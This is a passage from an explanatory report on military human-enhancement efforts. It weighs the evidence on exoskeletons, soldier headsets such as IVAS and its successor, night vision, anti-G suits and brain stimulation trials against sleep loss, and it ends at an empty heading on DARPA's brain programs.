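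Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that the HULC could carry up to 200 pounds (91 kg) for 20 km on one battery charge, and that its wearer could squat, crawl and lift with "minimal human exertion". The company made this claim as the US Army's laboratory at Natick began biomechanical tests. Eight months earlier, Lockheed Martin (2010) had said that treadmill tests would measure "anticipated decreases in metabolic cost". Neither announcement reported a measured decrease.

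The 91 kg load figure could be accurate even if the suit made walking more tiring. A soldier could carry that much in the suit but may tire sooner than with a lighter pack. According to Laser Wars, neither the HULC nor a rival suit from the same Pentagon program became suitable for field use. The later TALOS armored suit received much more publicity but did not get past the prototype stage.

### The right comparison

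Boynton and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers' claims had historically driven the US Army's evaluations. They propose instead to test experienced soldiers in ordinary equipment, then with the exoskeleton switched on, and then with it switched off. The soldiers would also crawl, climb ladders, run obstacle courses and shoot, because a suit that saves energy on a treadmill could still stop someone from taking cover.

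A switched-off exoskeleton adds weight without helping the wearer, so almost any device looks good compared with itself switched off. Harvard University's soft exosuit is an example. It has textiles around the waist and legs instead of a rigid frame, and cables that pull at chosen moments. Its lead researcher, Conor Walsh, told Scientific American that the aim was small amounts of help over a long time, not superhuman strength. In an early trial, the suit reduced the energy people used while walking with a load by 7.3% on average, according to the science site Labroots.

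The Harvard team later tuned the suit's pull to each person's gait, and seven soldiers wore it on a 12-mile cross-country hike in Maryland. The Engineer's *DARPA-funded soft exosuit gets put through its paces* reports that in seven people the tuned suit cut the metabolic energy used in walking by 14.8% compared with no suit, and by about 22% compared with the suit unpowered. If walking without the suit takes 100 units of energy, these figures imply about 85 units with the suit powered and 109 with it unpowered, so a soldier whose battery runs out would use about 9% more energy than if they had left the suit behind.

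Bryan, Franks and colleagues (2021) also cite savings of up to 22% in walking with a load, again relative to wearing a device that gives no assistance. The ankle device's 8% is relative to wearing no device, so comparing the two figures would greatly overestimate the progress since 2014. There has been some progress, because the tuned suit's 14.8%, also relative to wearing no device, is nearly double the ankle device's saving.

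An exoskeleton can also save its wearer energy without a battery. Collins, Wiggin and Sawicki (2015) built a light ankle exoskeleton with a spring alongside the calf muscles and a clutch that engages while the foot is on the ground. The spring stretches and recoils as the ankle moves. Muscles burn energy even when they only hold tension, so letting the spring and clutch hold some of it saves energy. Healthy people wearing the device used 7.2% less energy to walk, a reduction about as large as powered devices achieved at the time.

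Unlike most of the benefits of stimulants, these savings did not depend on the wearer being short of sleep. They are enhancements beyond the wearer's normal baseline, although they end as soon as the wearer takes the device off. Researchers can also measure and explain the savings and use what they learn to design better devices, so there is more reason to expect steady improvement from exoskeletons than from any of the drugs.

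### Practice

Short trials may overstate how much extra energy soldiers use with an exoskeleton, because the soldiers are not yet used to it. Three male soldiers carried 38 kg on a treadmill at eight speeds, from 1.8 to 6.0 km/h, with and without an unpowered load-bearing exoskeleton. At first, they used more energy with the exoskeleton. After nine days of practice, they used the same amount of energy with it as without it, or less. Three months later, each soldier still used less energy with the exoskeleton than in a fresh test without it. This last comparison is the most persuasive because a soldier who had only become fitter would have improved in both tests.

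Three people are too few to show how most soldiers would respond, and two of the researchers worked for the frame's manufacturer. The result is still a reason to be cautious about trials in which people wear a device for only a few minutes. It does not show that practice could have removed the 60% penalty in the Army's 2010 study, where the frame may have been the cause. Nine days of practice at the three hours a day the researchers suggest would also take 27 hours per soldier.

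### Back supports

By 2026 armies were more interested in simple devices that protect one part of the body. The U.S. Army's *Army, academia collaborate on exoskeleton to reduce Soldier injuries* (2022) describes SABER, an unpowered suit that supports the back during heavy lifting, such as ammunition resupply. In a 2023 study, 90% of the soldiers who used it in artillery exercises said they were better able to do their tasks, according to WIRED's *The US Army's Vision of Soldiers in Exoskeletons Lives On*.

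This is encouraging, because soldiers tend to abandon equipment that gets in their way. But it has the same weakness as the surveys of pilots on go pills, since the soldiers could only guess how they would have done without the suit.

A back support is meant mainly to prevent injuries, and neither a questionnaire nor an oxygen measurement can show whether it does. Laser Wars puts musculoskeletal injuries, mostly from overuse, at 95% of all US military injuries, so even a small reduction would be valuable, but it would be hard to detect. If 10% of ammunition handlers hurt their backs each year and a suit cut this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 soldiers with the suit and 3,200 without it to have a good chance of seeing the difference within a year.

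Armies are buying exoskeletons before they have that kind of evidence. Militarnyi's *German Army to Adopt Exoskeletons* (December 3, 2026) reported a German tender for up to 2,000 commercial exoskeletons for the lower back and 500 for the shoulders, neck and arms. German forces had been studying them since 2022 for jobs such as moving loads of up to 40 kg, and an engineering regiment judged prototypes favorably in a 2023 field test. The purchase is defensible because the devices are commercially available and the work is hard on people's backs. The German army could produce some of the missing evidence by recording who wears them and who is injured.

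### Edgerun and the Ukrainian trials

Ukraine's 7th Corps of air assault forces began testing leg exoskeletons with artillery crews in March 2026. Officials quoted by Militarnyi say each crew member carries 15 to 30 shells a day, weighing up to 50 kg each, which could add up to 1.5 metric tons. The corps says the devices help soldiers lift shells and run at up to 12 miles per hour, according to Popular Science's *Ukraine's military brings exoskeletons to the front line*. Top speed is weak evidence about fatigue, and the crews' main problem is lifting.

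The American start-up Edgerun has been testing a different device in Ukraine since the same month. It sits on the hips and helps the wearer walk, "pushing you forward like an e-bike" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*). A Russian-language summary of that report, Pressorg24's *Украина может получить американские боевые экзоскелеты, повышающие выносливость военнослужащих*, adds that the device should reduce the effort of moving with heavy equipment by 30% to 45%. Edgerun's founder, David Venegas, hoped to start selling a first batch of several hundred within four to six weeks. The current version takes no weight off the soldier's spine or legs.

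No independent measurement of Edgerun's device appears to have been public in early December 2026. The company's figure is hard to interpret because "effort" could mean the energy a soldier uses, the activity of certain muscles or how hard the walk feels. If it means energy use, the claim is very ambitious. For the average man in the ankle trial, whose net metabolic rate was 431 watts, a reduction of 30% to 45% would be 129 to 194 watts. If the hip device weighed 2 kg, the augmentation factor implies it would have to supply 56 to 82 watts of well-timed mechanical power. That is roughly two and a half to three and a half times what the ankle device supplied, and would drain a battery much faster.

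This rough calculation doesn't disprove the claim, because motors and batteries have improved since 2014 and muscles at the hip may have a different efficiency. But the claimed saving is two to three times the 14.8% that the Harvard team measured with individual tuning. A trial of a hip exoskeleton in simulated wildland firefighting work is also a reason for caution. The device reduced oxygen use by 5.6% and slightly raised people's ratings of their own exertion, but neither difference was statistically significant.

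Venegas reports considerable demand from Ukrainian brigades, which is some evidence that soldiers find the device useful. An independent laboratory could measure how useful it is by having soldiers carry their normal loads without the device, wearing it switched off, and wearing it switched on.

### Sending a machine instead

An exoskeleton makes a load easier to carry. Mooney and colleagues estimated that their ankle device saved someone wearing a 23 kg vest as much energy as taking 7 kg out of the vest. A vehicle, such as a cart or robot, could carry the whole load instead.

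Armies can already buy such robots. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that MAUL, a Ukrainian ground robot that delivers ammunition and evacuates casualties, costs $22,600 to $33,900. A robot that brings shells to a gun spares the crew part of the work. It also keeps a driver off a dangerous road, which no exoskeleton can do.

Mooney and colleagues point out that rough terrain and tight spaces often rule out vehicles, and that legs are more versatile than wheels. Somebody also has to load the robot and lift the shell into the gun, and a back support could help with both. Exoskeletons are therefore likely to remain useful for the parts of a job that vehicles can't do. They complement machines more than they help people compete with them, and the number of such jobs may shrink as robots improve.

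Lighter motors, denser batteries and better control of walking would improve exoskeletons, but they would also improve legged robots, so they may not narrow the gap between the two. Robots are also easier to design in some respects, because they do not have to fit around a body or protect a wearer's joints.

Even if a perfect exoskeleton let soldiers walk without using any extra energy, they would still need sleep, move at human speed and think no faster than before. The physical results therefore matter only where AI controls a machine that does physical work, and there the person in the suit has to compete with the machine on cost and endurance.

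Exoskeletons might do slightly more for human control of automated systems. Exhausting physical work can impair thinking, so a soldier who reaches a position less tired may be better at judging what an automated system is doing. The US Army's test plan includes memory and reaction tasks that could detect such an effect. Mooney and colleagues did not measure it, and saving 8% of the energy used in walking might not noticeably affect a soldier's judgment. Many people who supervise automated weapons sit at a console for most of a shift, where help with walking would be of no use.

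## Program histories: what was fielded and what was abandoned

Budgets, audits and cancellations show whether an army still wanted a device after paying for it and having ordinary soldiers wear it. A treadmill trial can't show this because it tests the device on only a few people for a few minutes.

A program's survival is weak evidence that its product works. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the auditor of the US Congress, argues that the Pentagon has an incentive to commit money quickly, before another program can take it, and often measures success by money spent. Cancellation goes against those incentives, so it is a stronger sign of trouble, although the trouble may be the price or a change in the kind of war an army is fighting.

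### TALOS, the "Iron Man" suit

In 2013 Admiral William McRaven, the head of US Special Operations Command, called for an "Iron Man" suit for the troops who enter defended buildings first. The Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS) was meant to combine armor, a powered exoskeleton, sensors and communications to make its wearer stronger, faster and harder to kill. A concept video from the command raised expectations further, according to DSIAC's *Sorry, Marvel Fans* (2019).

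*DOD Acquisition Structures for a Dynamic World* (Provaznik and Mittal, 2017) describes how the command put special forces operators, engineers and purchasing officials in one team instead of handing the job to a large defense company. The team built a series of prototypes, changing the requirements after each round of tests. It gave extra staff and money to mobility and power, which it considered the riskiest parts. One early requirement needed so much electricity for so long that only a two-stroke engine combined with batteries could have met it. The operators preferred a less capable suit and shorter missions to carrying an engine.

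Provaznik and Mittal judged TALOS a success in 2017. It had no cost overruns and had dealt with most of its major risks, and they expected a working prototype in summer 2018. In February 2019 the command's acquisition chief, James Smith, said of the suit, "It's not the Iron Man." A few months later the command ended the project after spending $80 million. Officials said the five-year effort had been too far ahead of what was possible, according to Breaking Defense's *SOCOM’s Iron Man Must Die, So Iron Man Spinoffs Might Live*.

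The favorable verdict of 2017 was about management. A team can keep to its budget and listen to its users without solving the central engineering problem, which here was how to move a heavily armored person using only the power they could carry.

Several parts outlasted the suit. The most successful was body armor that covers about 44% of the body, compared with 19% for the usual chest and back plates, and weighs no more. Special mission units were already wearing it in 2019. One officer said it would prevent twice as many fragment wounds. If fragments hit every part of the body equally and the armor stops all that strike it, 81 of every 100 would wound a soldier wearing the old plates and 56 would wound one wearing the new armor, a reduction of 31%. The team also produced a shirt that cools the wearer and monitors heart rate, a battery pack built into the armor, and audio that helps a soldier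 tell where a sound comes from.

The command planned to spend about $16 million testing more than a dozen such technologies. It grouped them under a new concept, the "hyper-enabled operator", which aimed to give operators better information instead of stronger bodies. Each operator would use cloud computing over secure links and see the results on a helmet display. Small ankle and knee exoskeletons that the wearer could quickly take off remained options. General Richard Clarke, then the command's leader, said the aim was an advantage "in the cognitive space", and that the operator could as easily be a pilot or a diver as a soldier on foot.

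### Land Warrior

The US Army had already spent 14 years trying to give soldiers better information. It began Land Warrior in 1993 because infantrymen lose track of one another and of the battle once they leave their vehicles and spread out. The system combined a radio, a computer, digital maps, position reports and images from a thermal sight.

Provaznik and Mittal describe the tests of Land Warrior. In 2002 soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division found it unreliable. Rangers said the same in 2003 and objected to the price. In 2004 a squad with Land Warrior did well in a side-by-side experiment against a squad with ordinary equipment, and the Army's vice chief of staff ordered sets for a battalion of 440 people. The following year the Army switched to a rival system, which performed poorly, and then returned to Land Warrior. At a demonstration for senior officials in 2006, soldiers complained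 bitterly about its size, weight and setup. The Army canceled it in 2007, after spending $500 million.

Consumer electronics overtook Land Warrior during the program's 14 years, as mobile phones developed from simple handsets into smartphones with maps and cameras. Soldiers could see that an enemy might buy something better in a shop. The Army had also designed Land Warrior for battles between states, but after 2001 it needed equipment for small units patrolling large areas.

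Provaznik and Mittal describe the outcome in one place as "limited fielding" and in another as no fielding at all. Both descriptions are defensible because one battalion took the system to Iraq in 2007, but the Army never issued it generally. The Army kept the idea in a later system, Nett Warrior, which puts maps, messages and the positions of friendly troops on a smartphone that soldiers wear on the chest.

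### IVAS

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a much larger attempt at the same goal. In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Microsoft adapted its HoloLens, a commercial headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view. The military version added night and thermal sensors, a compass, a body-worn computer, a radio and three batteries. The headset could also display the picture from a soldier's rifle sight. The Army wanted more than 100,000 soldiers to train, rehearse and fight with it.

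The decisive test took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes how an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also shot on three ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment.

The company did better on its missions with the old equipment than with IVAS. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain, headaches, dizziness, neck strain or tunnel vision. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test*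 (2022). Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, although the device was supposed to improve their awareness of the battlefield. They preferred their night-vision goggles and Nett Warrior.

Three missions are a small sample, and the soldiers had far more practice with their own equipment. Exoskeleton wearers improved after several days of use, and headset wearers might too. But practice would not fix a poor low-light sensor, and the mission results, the shooting results and the soldiers' opinions were all consistent. The test was also more demanding than most augmentations face, because it compared the headset with the soldiers' existing equipment on the tasks for which the Army had bought the headset.

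By then the Army had begun buying headsets. It acquired 5,000 of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor but never went through an operational test. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, reports that almost 10,000 headsets are obsolete and in storage, and that the Army will not issue any of them. The program cost about $1.8 billion, or roughly $180,000 per stored headset if all development costs are included. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general had warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers did not want, because it had never defined how much user acceptance was enough. The warning about acceptance was right, but the cancellation limited the loss to about 8% of that sum.

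Accounts of the last version, 1.2, conflict. The Army told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the version's sensor and reliability were good enough but that it was "unaffordable to produce at scale" (Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*). GAO says version 1.2 did not adequately fix the poor low-light performance or the weight on the helmet. An operational test could have settled the matter, but DOT&E recorded none in fiscal 2024, and the Army canceled the one it had scheduled for April 2025.

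### The successor in late 2026

Microsoft asked to leave the program in February 2025, and in April the Army approved the transfer of the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. That month the Army also stopped all testing and production of IVAS and named the planned replacement Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), according to the fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. It then awarded prototype contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up. It also chose Elbit Systems of America, now Twenty-Six Defense, which introduced Primex, a headset with night vision and augmented reality, in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*).

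The new designs respond to the complaints about IVAS. Anduril's first version uses glasses developed with Meta and Oakley, and the display weighs about 110 grams. At night, a bar of sensors folds down over the glasses. The company has cut some functions from 21 button clicks to two. *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Rangers tried this version in the summer of 2026, but that Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish their comments. Quay Barnett, an Anduril executive, conceded that this version was not the right solution for night use.

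The second version will replace the folding bar with a digital night-vision display close to the eye. Anduril says the display will widen the field of view by about 70% compared with current goggles. The company is due to deliver 170 of these prototypes, with tests starting in late January or early February 2027, and a production award could follow in fiscal 2028. Rivet had delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses by October 2026. As of early December, SBMC consists of prototypes, and no operational test results are public. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program* reports that the House Armed Services Committee has asked for a GAO report on how the Army is buying the system.

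Plans for the glasses are growing more ambitious again, though the basic display is still unproven. Barnett wants to put the most advanced AI models on the soldier's body. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, envisions a soldier who commands an AI agent, which commands robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). The soldier would then use the glasses to control machines as well as to see and shoot better. A test like the one in 2022, which measured mission performance, marksmanship and symptoms, would not show whether the soldier understood what the agent was doing.

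### Was procurement to blame?

Provaznik and Mittal blame Land Warrior's failure on the traditional way of buying weapons, in which a contractor works for years toward fixed requirements. They recommended the TALOS team as the remedy, but TALOS failed too. IVAS used a third method, a fast track with a commercial technology company and frequent trials by soldiers. It cost more than three times as much as Land Warrior and TALOS combined.

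GAO attributes the IVAS failure to poor product development. It says the program collected soldiers' feedback without acting on it adequately and began production with little evidence from realistic tests. Carmen Malone, an assistant inspector general, told Congress that overambitious requirements had led the Army to adopt immature technologies. Both explanations are plausible. Bad procurement explains why the Army bought 10,000 headsets before it knew whether soldiers could use them, but not why wearing one made people feel ill. Users of commercial headsets report similar symptoms.

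TALOS may have been the best-run of the three programs, since it ended after five years, cost less than a twentieth as much as IVAS and produced useful armor.

### Night vision and anti-G suits

Two older devices succeeded where these programs failed. Night-vision goggles turn faint light into electrons, multiply them, and use them to light up a small screen in front of the eye, producing an image thousands of times brighter than the scene. A few American soldiers used bulky infrared rifle scopes in 1945, and goggles came into service in the 1970s. The goggles let infantry move and pilots fly on nights when they would otherwise have had to stop or use lights that gave them away.

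Armies are still buying night-vision goggles. In October 2026 the manufacturer L3Harris announced a $55 million US Army award that takes its newest goggles directly into full-rate production, according to FW Mag's *The Dismounted Soldier of the Future*. Soldiers accept drawbacks such as a narrow field of view and weight on the neck because they would see almost nothing in the dark without the goggles.

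The anti-G suit solves a problem of blood pressure. In a hard turn, a pilot's blood becomes several times heavier, and the heart struggles to push it up to the head. The eyes and brain are about 30 cm above the heart, so each G (one G is the normal pull of gravity) takes about 23 millimeters of mercury off the pressure that reaches them. If the pressure at the heart is 100, the supply runs out at

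100 / 23 ≈ 4.3 G

In a hard turn, blood collects in a pilot's lower body, and the pilot loses first vision and then consciousness. An anti-G suit has bladders around the legs and abdomen that inflate during the turn and squeeze the blood vessels to keep blood from pooling there, which raises the pilot's tolerance by roughly 1 to 1.5 G. The Canadian researcher Wilbur Franks developed a water-filled version that naval pilots wore in combat in 1942, and air-filled suits have been standard for fighter pilots since late in the Second World War. With training in how to tense their muscles and breathe, pilots in modern suits can withstand 9 G for short periods.

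Night-vision equipment and anti-G suits both enhance people beyond their normal baseline. Without them, even well-rested people black out at high G and cannot see in near-total darkness.

Both devices are simple to use and have one clear function. They are also worn and removable, but so were Land Warrior and IVAS, so those features can't explain the difference in outcome. Simplicity probably mattered more, since soldiers disliked Land Warrior's setup and found IVAS cumbersome. Being able to remove a device does help an army learn what it contributes. A soldier can lift the goggles, look into the dark and immediately see the difference they make, a comparison that pilots who took go pills never had.

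Giving a device a single function also limits the damage when it fails. IVAS put the map, the rifle sight, the night vision and the view of the ground into one display, so a fault in the display interfered with everything the soldier was doing. Nett Warrior has several functions too, but a soldier can ignore a phone on the chest while shooting. The more useful rule may be that a device should do its job without interfering with the soldier's other tasks. The surviving parts of TALOS fit this rule. However, it is easy to find common features in successes in hindsight, and many simple devices must have failed without being recorded.

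Night-vision goggles are also a borderline case of augmentation. If they count only as equipment, the record of widely used augmentations is much shorter. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (2026) surveyed what the US military has issued and called it "relatively modest": night vision, sensors that track soldiers' health, and freeze-dried plasma for treating the wounded. More radical ideas, such as red blood cells that release helpful compounds under stress, remain research projects or proposals.

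Night vision and G-force protection both succeeded, but neither gives people a lasting advantage over machines. Engineers can put a night-vision sensor on a drone as easily as on a helmet, and an aircraft with no pilot on board can turn hard without the risk of anyone blacking out.

### What the official reviews expected

The JASON study of 2008 helps to explain why only large gains changed what armies could do. In the Lanchester model of combat, when one side wins with light losses, its casualty rate changes approximately as follows:

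δC_A / C_A ≈ −δk_A / k_A − 2 × δA / A

C_A is the share of the winning side's troops who become casualties, k_A is the effectiveness of each soldier, A is the initial number of soldiers, and δ marks a small change in each. Making every soldier 16% more effective reduces casualties by about 16%, but so does sending 8% more soldiers. An enhancement program therefore competes with recruitment as well as other technologies. A device that doubled effectiveness would halve casualties. Night vision may come close to that against an enemy who cannot see in the dark, but it loses much of its value once both sides have it.

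Special forces often see themselves as military Olympians, but Williams rejects the analogy because they rarely compete against equally elite opponents and usually face a larger number of ordinary enemies and obstacles. This argument is convincing for attrition, but less so for a duel between two snipers or fighter pilots, where a slight advantage can decide who survives.

In the study, JASON concluded that the most immediate human factor in military effectiveness was the decline in performance under stress, especially from lack of sleep. An enemy who solved that problem would be a serious threat, but JASON thought a solution was unlikely in the near future. It found that the effects of dietary supplements were small and variable, and unlikely to be of direct military use. It also recommended training analysts to examine the statistics behind enhancement claims, because people tend to accept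 good news uncritically.

JASON was more optimistic about new drugs that act on the connections between brain cells, and expected them to affect learning far more than modafinil does. CX717, a drug from the main class JASON had in mind, had already failed to help tired volunteers.

The National Research Council's *Human Performance Modification* (2012) reviewed research worldwide to assess what foreign powers might develop. It covered human cognition as a computational problem, biological modification, and brain–computer interfaces, and considered ways to degrade an enemy's performance as well as improve one's own. The council wrote that armed forces would "undoubtedly" adopt such innovations, but expected few to remain purely military because the commercial research behind them was international.

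The second prediction has held up better than the first. Smartphones overtook Land Warrior, IVAS grew out of a commercial headset, and Anduril's glasses come from a partnership with Meta. But 14 years later, the biological and brain-based methods are still largely absent from ordinary units.

### Sarcos and the wider record

Sarcos, a commercial robotics company in Utah, also gave up on augmentation. It began developing powered exoskeletons with Pentagon research money in 2000. Its later Guardian XO, a full-body electric suit, was meant to let a worker lift 200 pounds (91 kg) repeatedly. In November 2023 the company stopped developing hardware so it could concentrate on AI software for robots, and in 2024 it renamed itself Palladyne AI.

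A company with more than two decades of experience thus decided that it had better prospects making robots more capable than making people stronger. This is suggestive, but the decision may reflect a shortage of cash or investors' enthusiasm for AI in 2023. It doesn't show that a powered suit can never be worthwhile.

The table sets Sarcos beside ten other programs.

| Program | Start | Aim | Known cost | Outcome by late 2026 | Main reason |
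|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-G suits | Early 1940s | Keep pilots conscious in hard turns | No overall figure | Standard for fighter pilots | Clear benefit from one function |
| US Air Force go pills | 1960 | Keep tired crews awake | No overall figure | Decades of use; modafinil later replaced dextroamphetamine | Cheap and effective against fatigue |
| Hardiman | 1960s | Lift 1,000 pounds | Not known | Never usable | Violent, uncontrolled movement |
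| US night-vision goggles | 1970s | See in the dark | No overall figure | Widely fielded; new model entering full production | Large, immediate benefit |
| Land Warrior | 1993 | Give infantry maps, messages and images | $500 million | Canceled in 2007 after limited use | Weight, unreliability and better consumer devices |
| Sarcos exoskeletons | 2000 | Multiply the wearer's strength | Not known | Company left hardware in 2023 | Better prospects in robot software |
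| CX717 | Mid-2000s | Maintain thinking without sleep | Not known | No known military adoption | No consistent benefit in people |
| HULC | By 2010 | Carry 200 pounds | Not known | Not fielded | Never became suitable for field use |
| TALOS | 2013 | Armored, powered combat suit | $80 million | Ended in 2019; some parts in use | Suit too far ahead of available technology |
| IVAS | 2018 | Combine night vision, maps and aiming | $1.8 billion | Nearly 10,000 headsets in storage | Discomfort and worse results than old equipment |
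| SBMC | 2025 | Replace IVAS | $354 million in two prototype contracts | Prototypes in testing | Undecided |

The programs in the table cover drugs, strength, sight and information, and all have a public record of what their sponsors wanted and what happened. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that failed can't be used to estimate how often augmentation fails. Almost all are American, because the United States spends heavily and publishes its audits. The table includes the two clearest successes because they succeeded, and the large failures because they attracted auditors and journalists. Secret projects are missing whatever their results, as are small ones that ended quietly.

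Comparisons between the programs are more reliable than the count. The devices that lasted gave soldiers a benefit they could notice immediately, with weight and discomfort they were willing to tolerate. The programs that tried to transform the whole soldier at once produced either a few useful components or headsets that ended up in a warehouse.

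## Experiments with brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces

Ordinary military units still rarely use brain devices, so the evidence about them comes from laboratory trials, research programs and a small number of patients with implants. Brain stimulation sends weak electricity into the nervous system to make people more alert or quicker to learn, so it has much the same purpose as a stimulant drug. People who say that humans should merge with AI usually have brain–computer interfaces in mind.

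### How electrical stimulation might work

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current of about 2 milliamps between electrodes on the scalp, often for 30 minutes. A nerve cell fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. The current is too weak to make a cell fire by itself, but it shifts the voltage and so changes how readily the cell fires (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025, *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance*). In the standard account, cells near the positive electrode fire more readily and cells near the negative one less readily.

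The other main method targets the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem down the neck to the heart and other organs, and has a branch at the ear. Electrodes on the skin can stimulate it at the neck or the ear. Signals in the nerve travel up to the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem that supplies most of the cortex's norepinephrine, a chemical messenger. Dextroamphetamine also raises norepinephrine, so stimulating the nerve might keep people awake without a drug. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems* treats this mechanism as well established. However, Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues (2025) call it still largely unknown in *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*.

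### Scalp current compared with caffeine

The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio ran the best-known military trials of tDCS. In *Enhancing vigilance in operators with prefrontal cortex transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)* (2014), 19 volunteers detected more targets in a long monitoring task with tDCS than with sham stimulation, in which the electrodes deliver no effective current.

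McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2014) then compared tDCS with caffeine in *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine*. Thirty military staff worked a normal day and stayed in the laboratory until they had been awake for 30 hours. At 4 a.m., ten received 2 milliamps to the front of the brain for half an hour, ten chewed caffeine gum and had sham stimulation, and ten had neither treatment. According to the Oxford Martin School, volunteers in the vigilance test watched a dot move around a circle and clicked whenever it jumped, which happened about 12 times in half an hour.

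At 8 a.m. the tDCS group scored about 60%, compared with 30% for each of the other two groups, according to NDTV's *Half an hour of brain stimulation on sleep-deprived military staff*. If the scores are the share of jumps that people noticed, that is about seven in 12, compared with fewer than four. The difference is large, but each group had only ten people. Oddly, the benefit of caffeine wore off after two hours, whereas the Dutch air force volunteers who took caffeine just after midnight were still reacting faster than the placebo group at 8 a.m. tDCS may have looked so good partly because the caffeine did unusually badly.

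Later results have been mixed. *Impact of neuromodulation on excessive daytime sleepiness* describes a trial in which 23 people received both real and sham stimulation. The real current reduced measured sleepiness and prevented a drop in vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* lists many studies in which tDCS had no effect on sustained monitoring and several in which it helped. *Combined Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation and Virtual Reality in Healthy Populations* reports that most sham-controlled studies of attention and learning found no advantage when tDCS was combined with virtual reality. Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024), who work mainly at a US Army laboratory, add in *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement* that few studies have checked whether tDCS impairs other kinds of thinking.

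Different settings might explain the disagreement, but researchers have not found which ones matter. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* pooled 93 results from 15 vigilance studies. Neither the position of the electrodes nor the direction of the current predicted how well people did. This fits poorly with the standard account, in which reversing the current should reverse its effect. However, 83 of the 93 results came from the same current direction, so there were few others to compare them with.

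### Stimulating the vagus nerve

The Air Force laboratory turned to the vagus nerve partly because current applied to the scalp has to cross the skull, a good insulator, and then much of the brain to reach the brainstem. The laboratory had also found that tDCS did not help sleep-deprived people on a multitasking test. This was disappointing because ten Air Force personnel who received tDCS had once done about 30% better than a comparison group on a similar test, according to *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface*.

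In *Cervical transcutaneous vagal nerve stimulation (ctVNS) improves human cognitive performance* (McIntire, McKinley and colleagues, 2021), 40 people stayed awake for 34 hours. At 7 p.m., half of them used a headache-treatment device to stimulate the vagus nerve in their necks for a few minutes, and the other half had sham stimulation. By 7 the next morning, when everyone had been awake for about 24 hours, multitasking performance had fallen by 5% in the stimulated group and 15% in the sham group, so the stimulation seemed to prevent two thirds of the loss. The stimulated group also did better on the psychomotor vigilance task over the whole trial and felt less tired.

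The trial also tested memory and the monitoring of a clock-like display, and stimulation helped with neither. The second failure is more surprising, because tDCS had produced its striking 2014 result on a very similar task. On the vigilance task, the groups did not differ significantly at any single hour. McIntire and colleagues interpreted the multitasking result as a return toward baseline, and found that stimulation did not improve the parts of the test that sleep loss had not impaired.

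Bottenheft and other Dutch researchers tried to reproduce this benefit in special operations forces and their support units. They gave 19 men real stimulation of the neck and 15 men sham stimulation, then tested them through the night. Sleep loss worsened performance on all three computer tests, but the stimulation had no significant effect on any of them or on a simulated gun battle in virtual reality. The researchers calculated that 24 men would be enough to detect a moderate effect, so the null result is some evidence against a benefit of that size, though the study could have missed a small one.

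Bottenheft and colleagues suspect they used too strong a current or stimulated too briefly, for two minutes on each side of the neck. The Air Force paper gives a total of 12 minutes. But *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* (Passi, Närväinen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Air Force method as two minutes on each side, so it is unclear which dose others should copy.

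Passi and colleagues took the idea into the field with 48 Finnish border guard conscripts, who spent a night marching and keeping watch around their barracks. Four minutes of stimulation at the ear had no detectable effect on reaction time until 5 a.m. By 7 a.m., the researchers' model puts the slowing at 258 milliseconds without stimulation. Each milliamp of current reduced this by 6.7 milliseconds, so at the typical setting of 20 milliamps the slowing was

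258 − (20 × 6.7) = 124 milliseconds

That would be useful, but the estimate is very uncertain. The reduction at 20 milliamps could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 255 milliseconds. The effect became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted their model for the way reaction times spread out during the night. The adjustment was reasonable, but a result that depends on it needs repeating. Stimulation did not help the conscripts hold back a wrong response, which is closer to deciding whether to shoot.

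The Finnish conscripts did better with stronger current, while the Dutch soldiers tended to do worse with it. The two teams stimulated different places, so both results could be real, but a commander could not yet choose a setting with any confidence.

There is less evidence about rested people. *Cognitive function and brain activation* reports some gains in memory, language and attention among 21 healthy adults after neck stimulation. The Air Force laboratory also reported that volunteers who had stimulation on four consecutive days were still more accurate on a vigilance test 90 days later. A lasting gain from a few minutes of current would be more valuable than anything the stimulant trials found, so this result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

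### DARPA's brain programs

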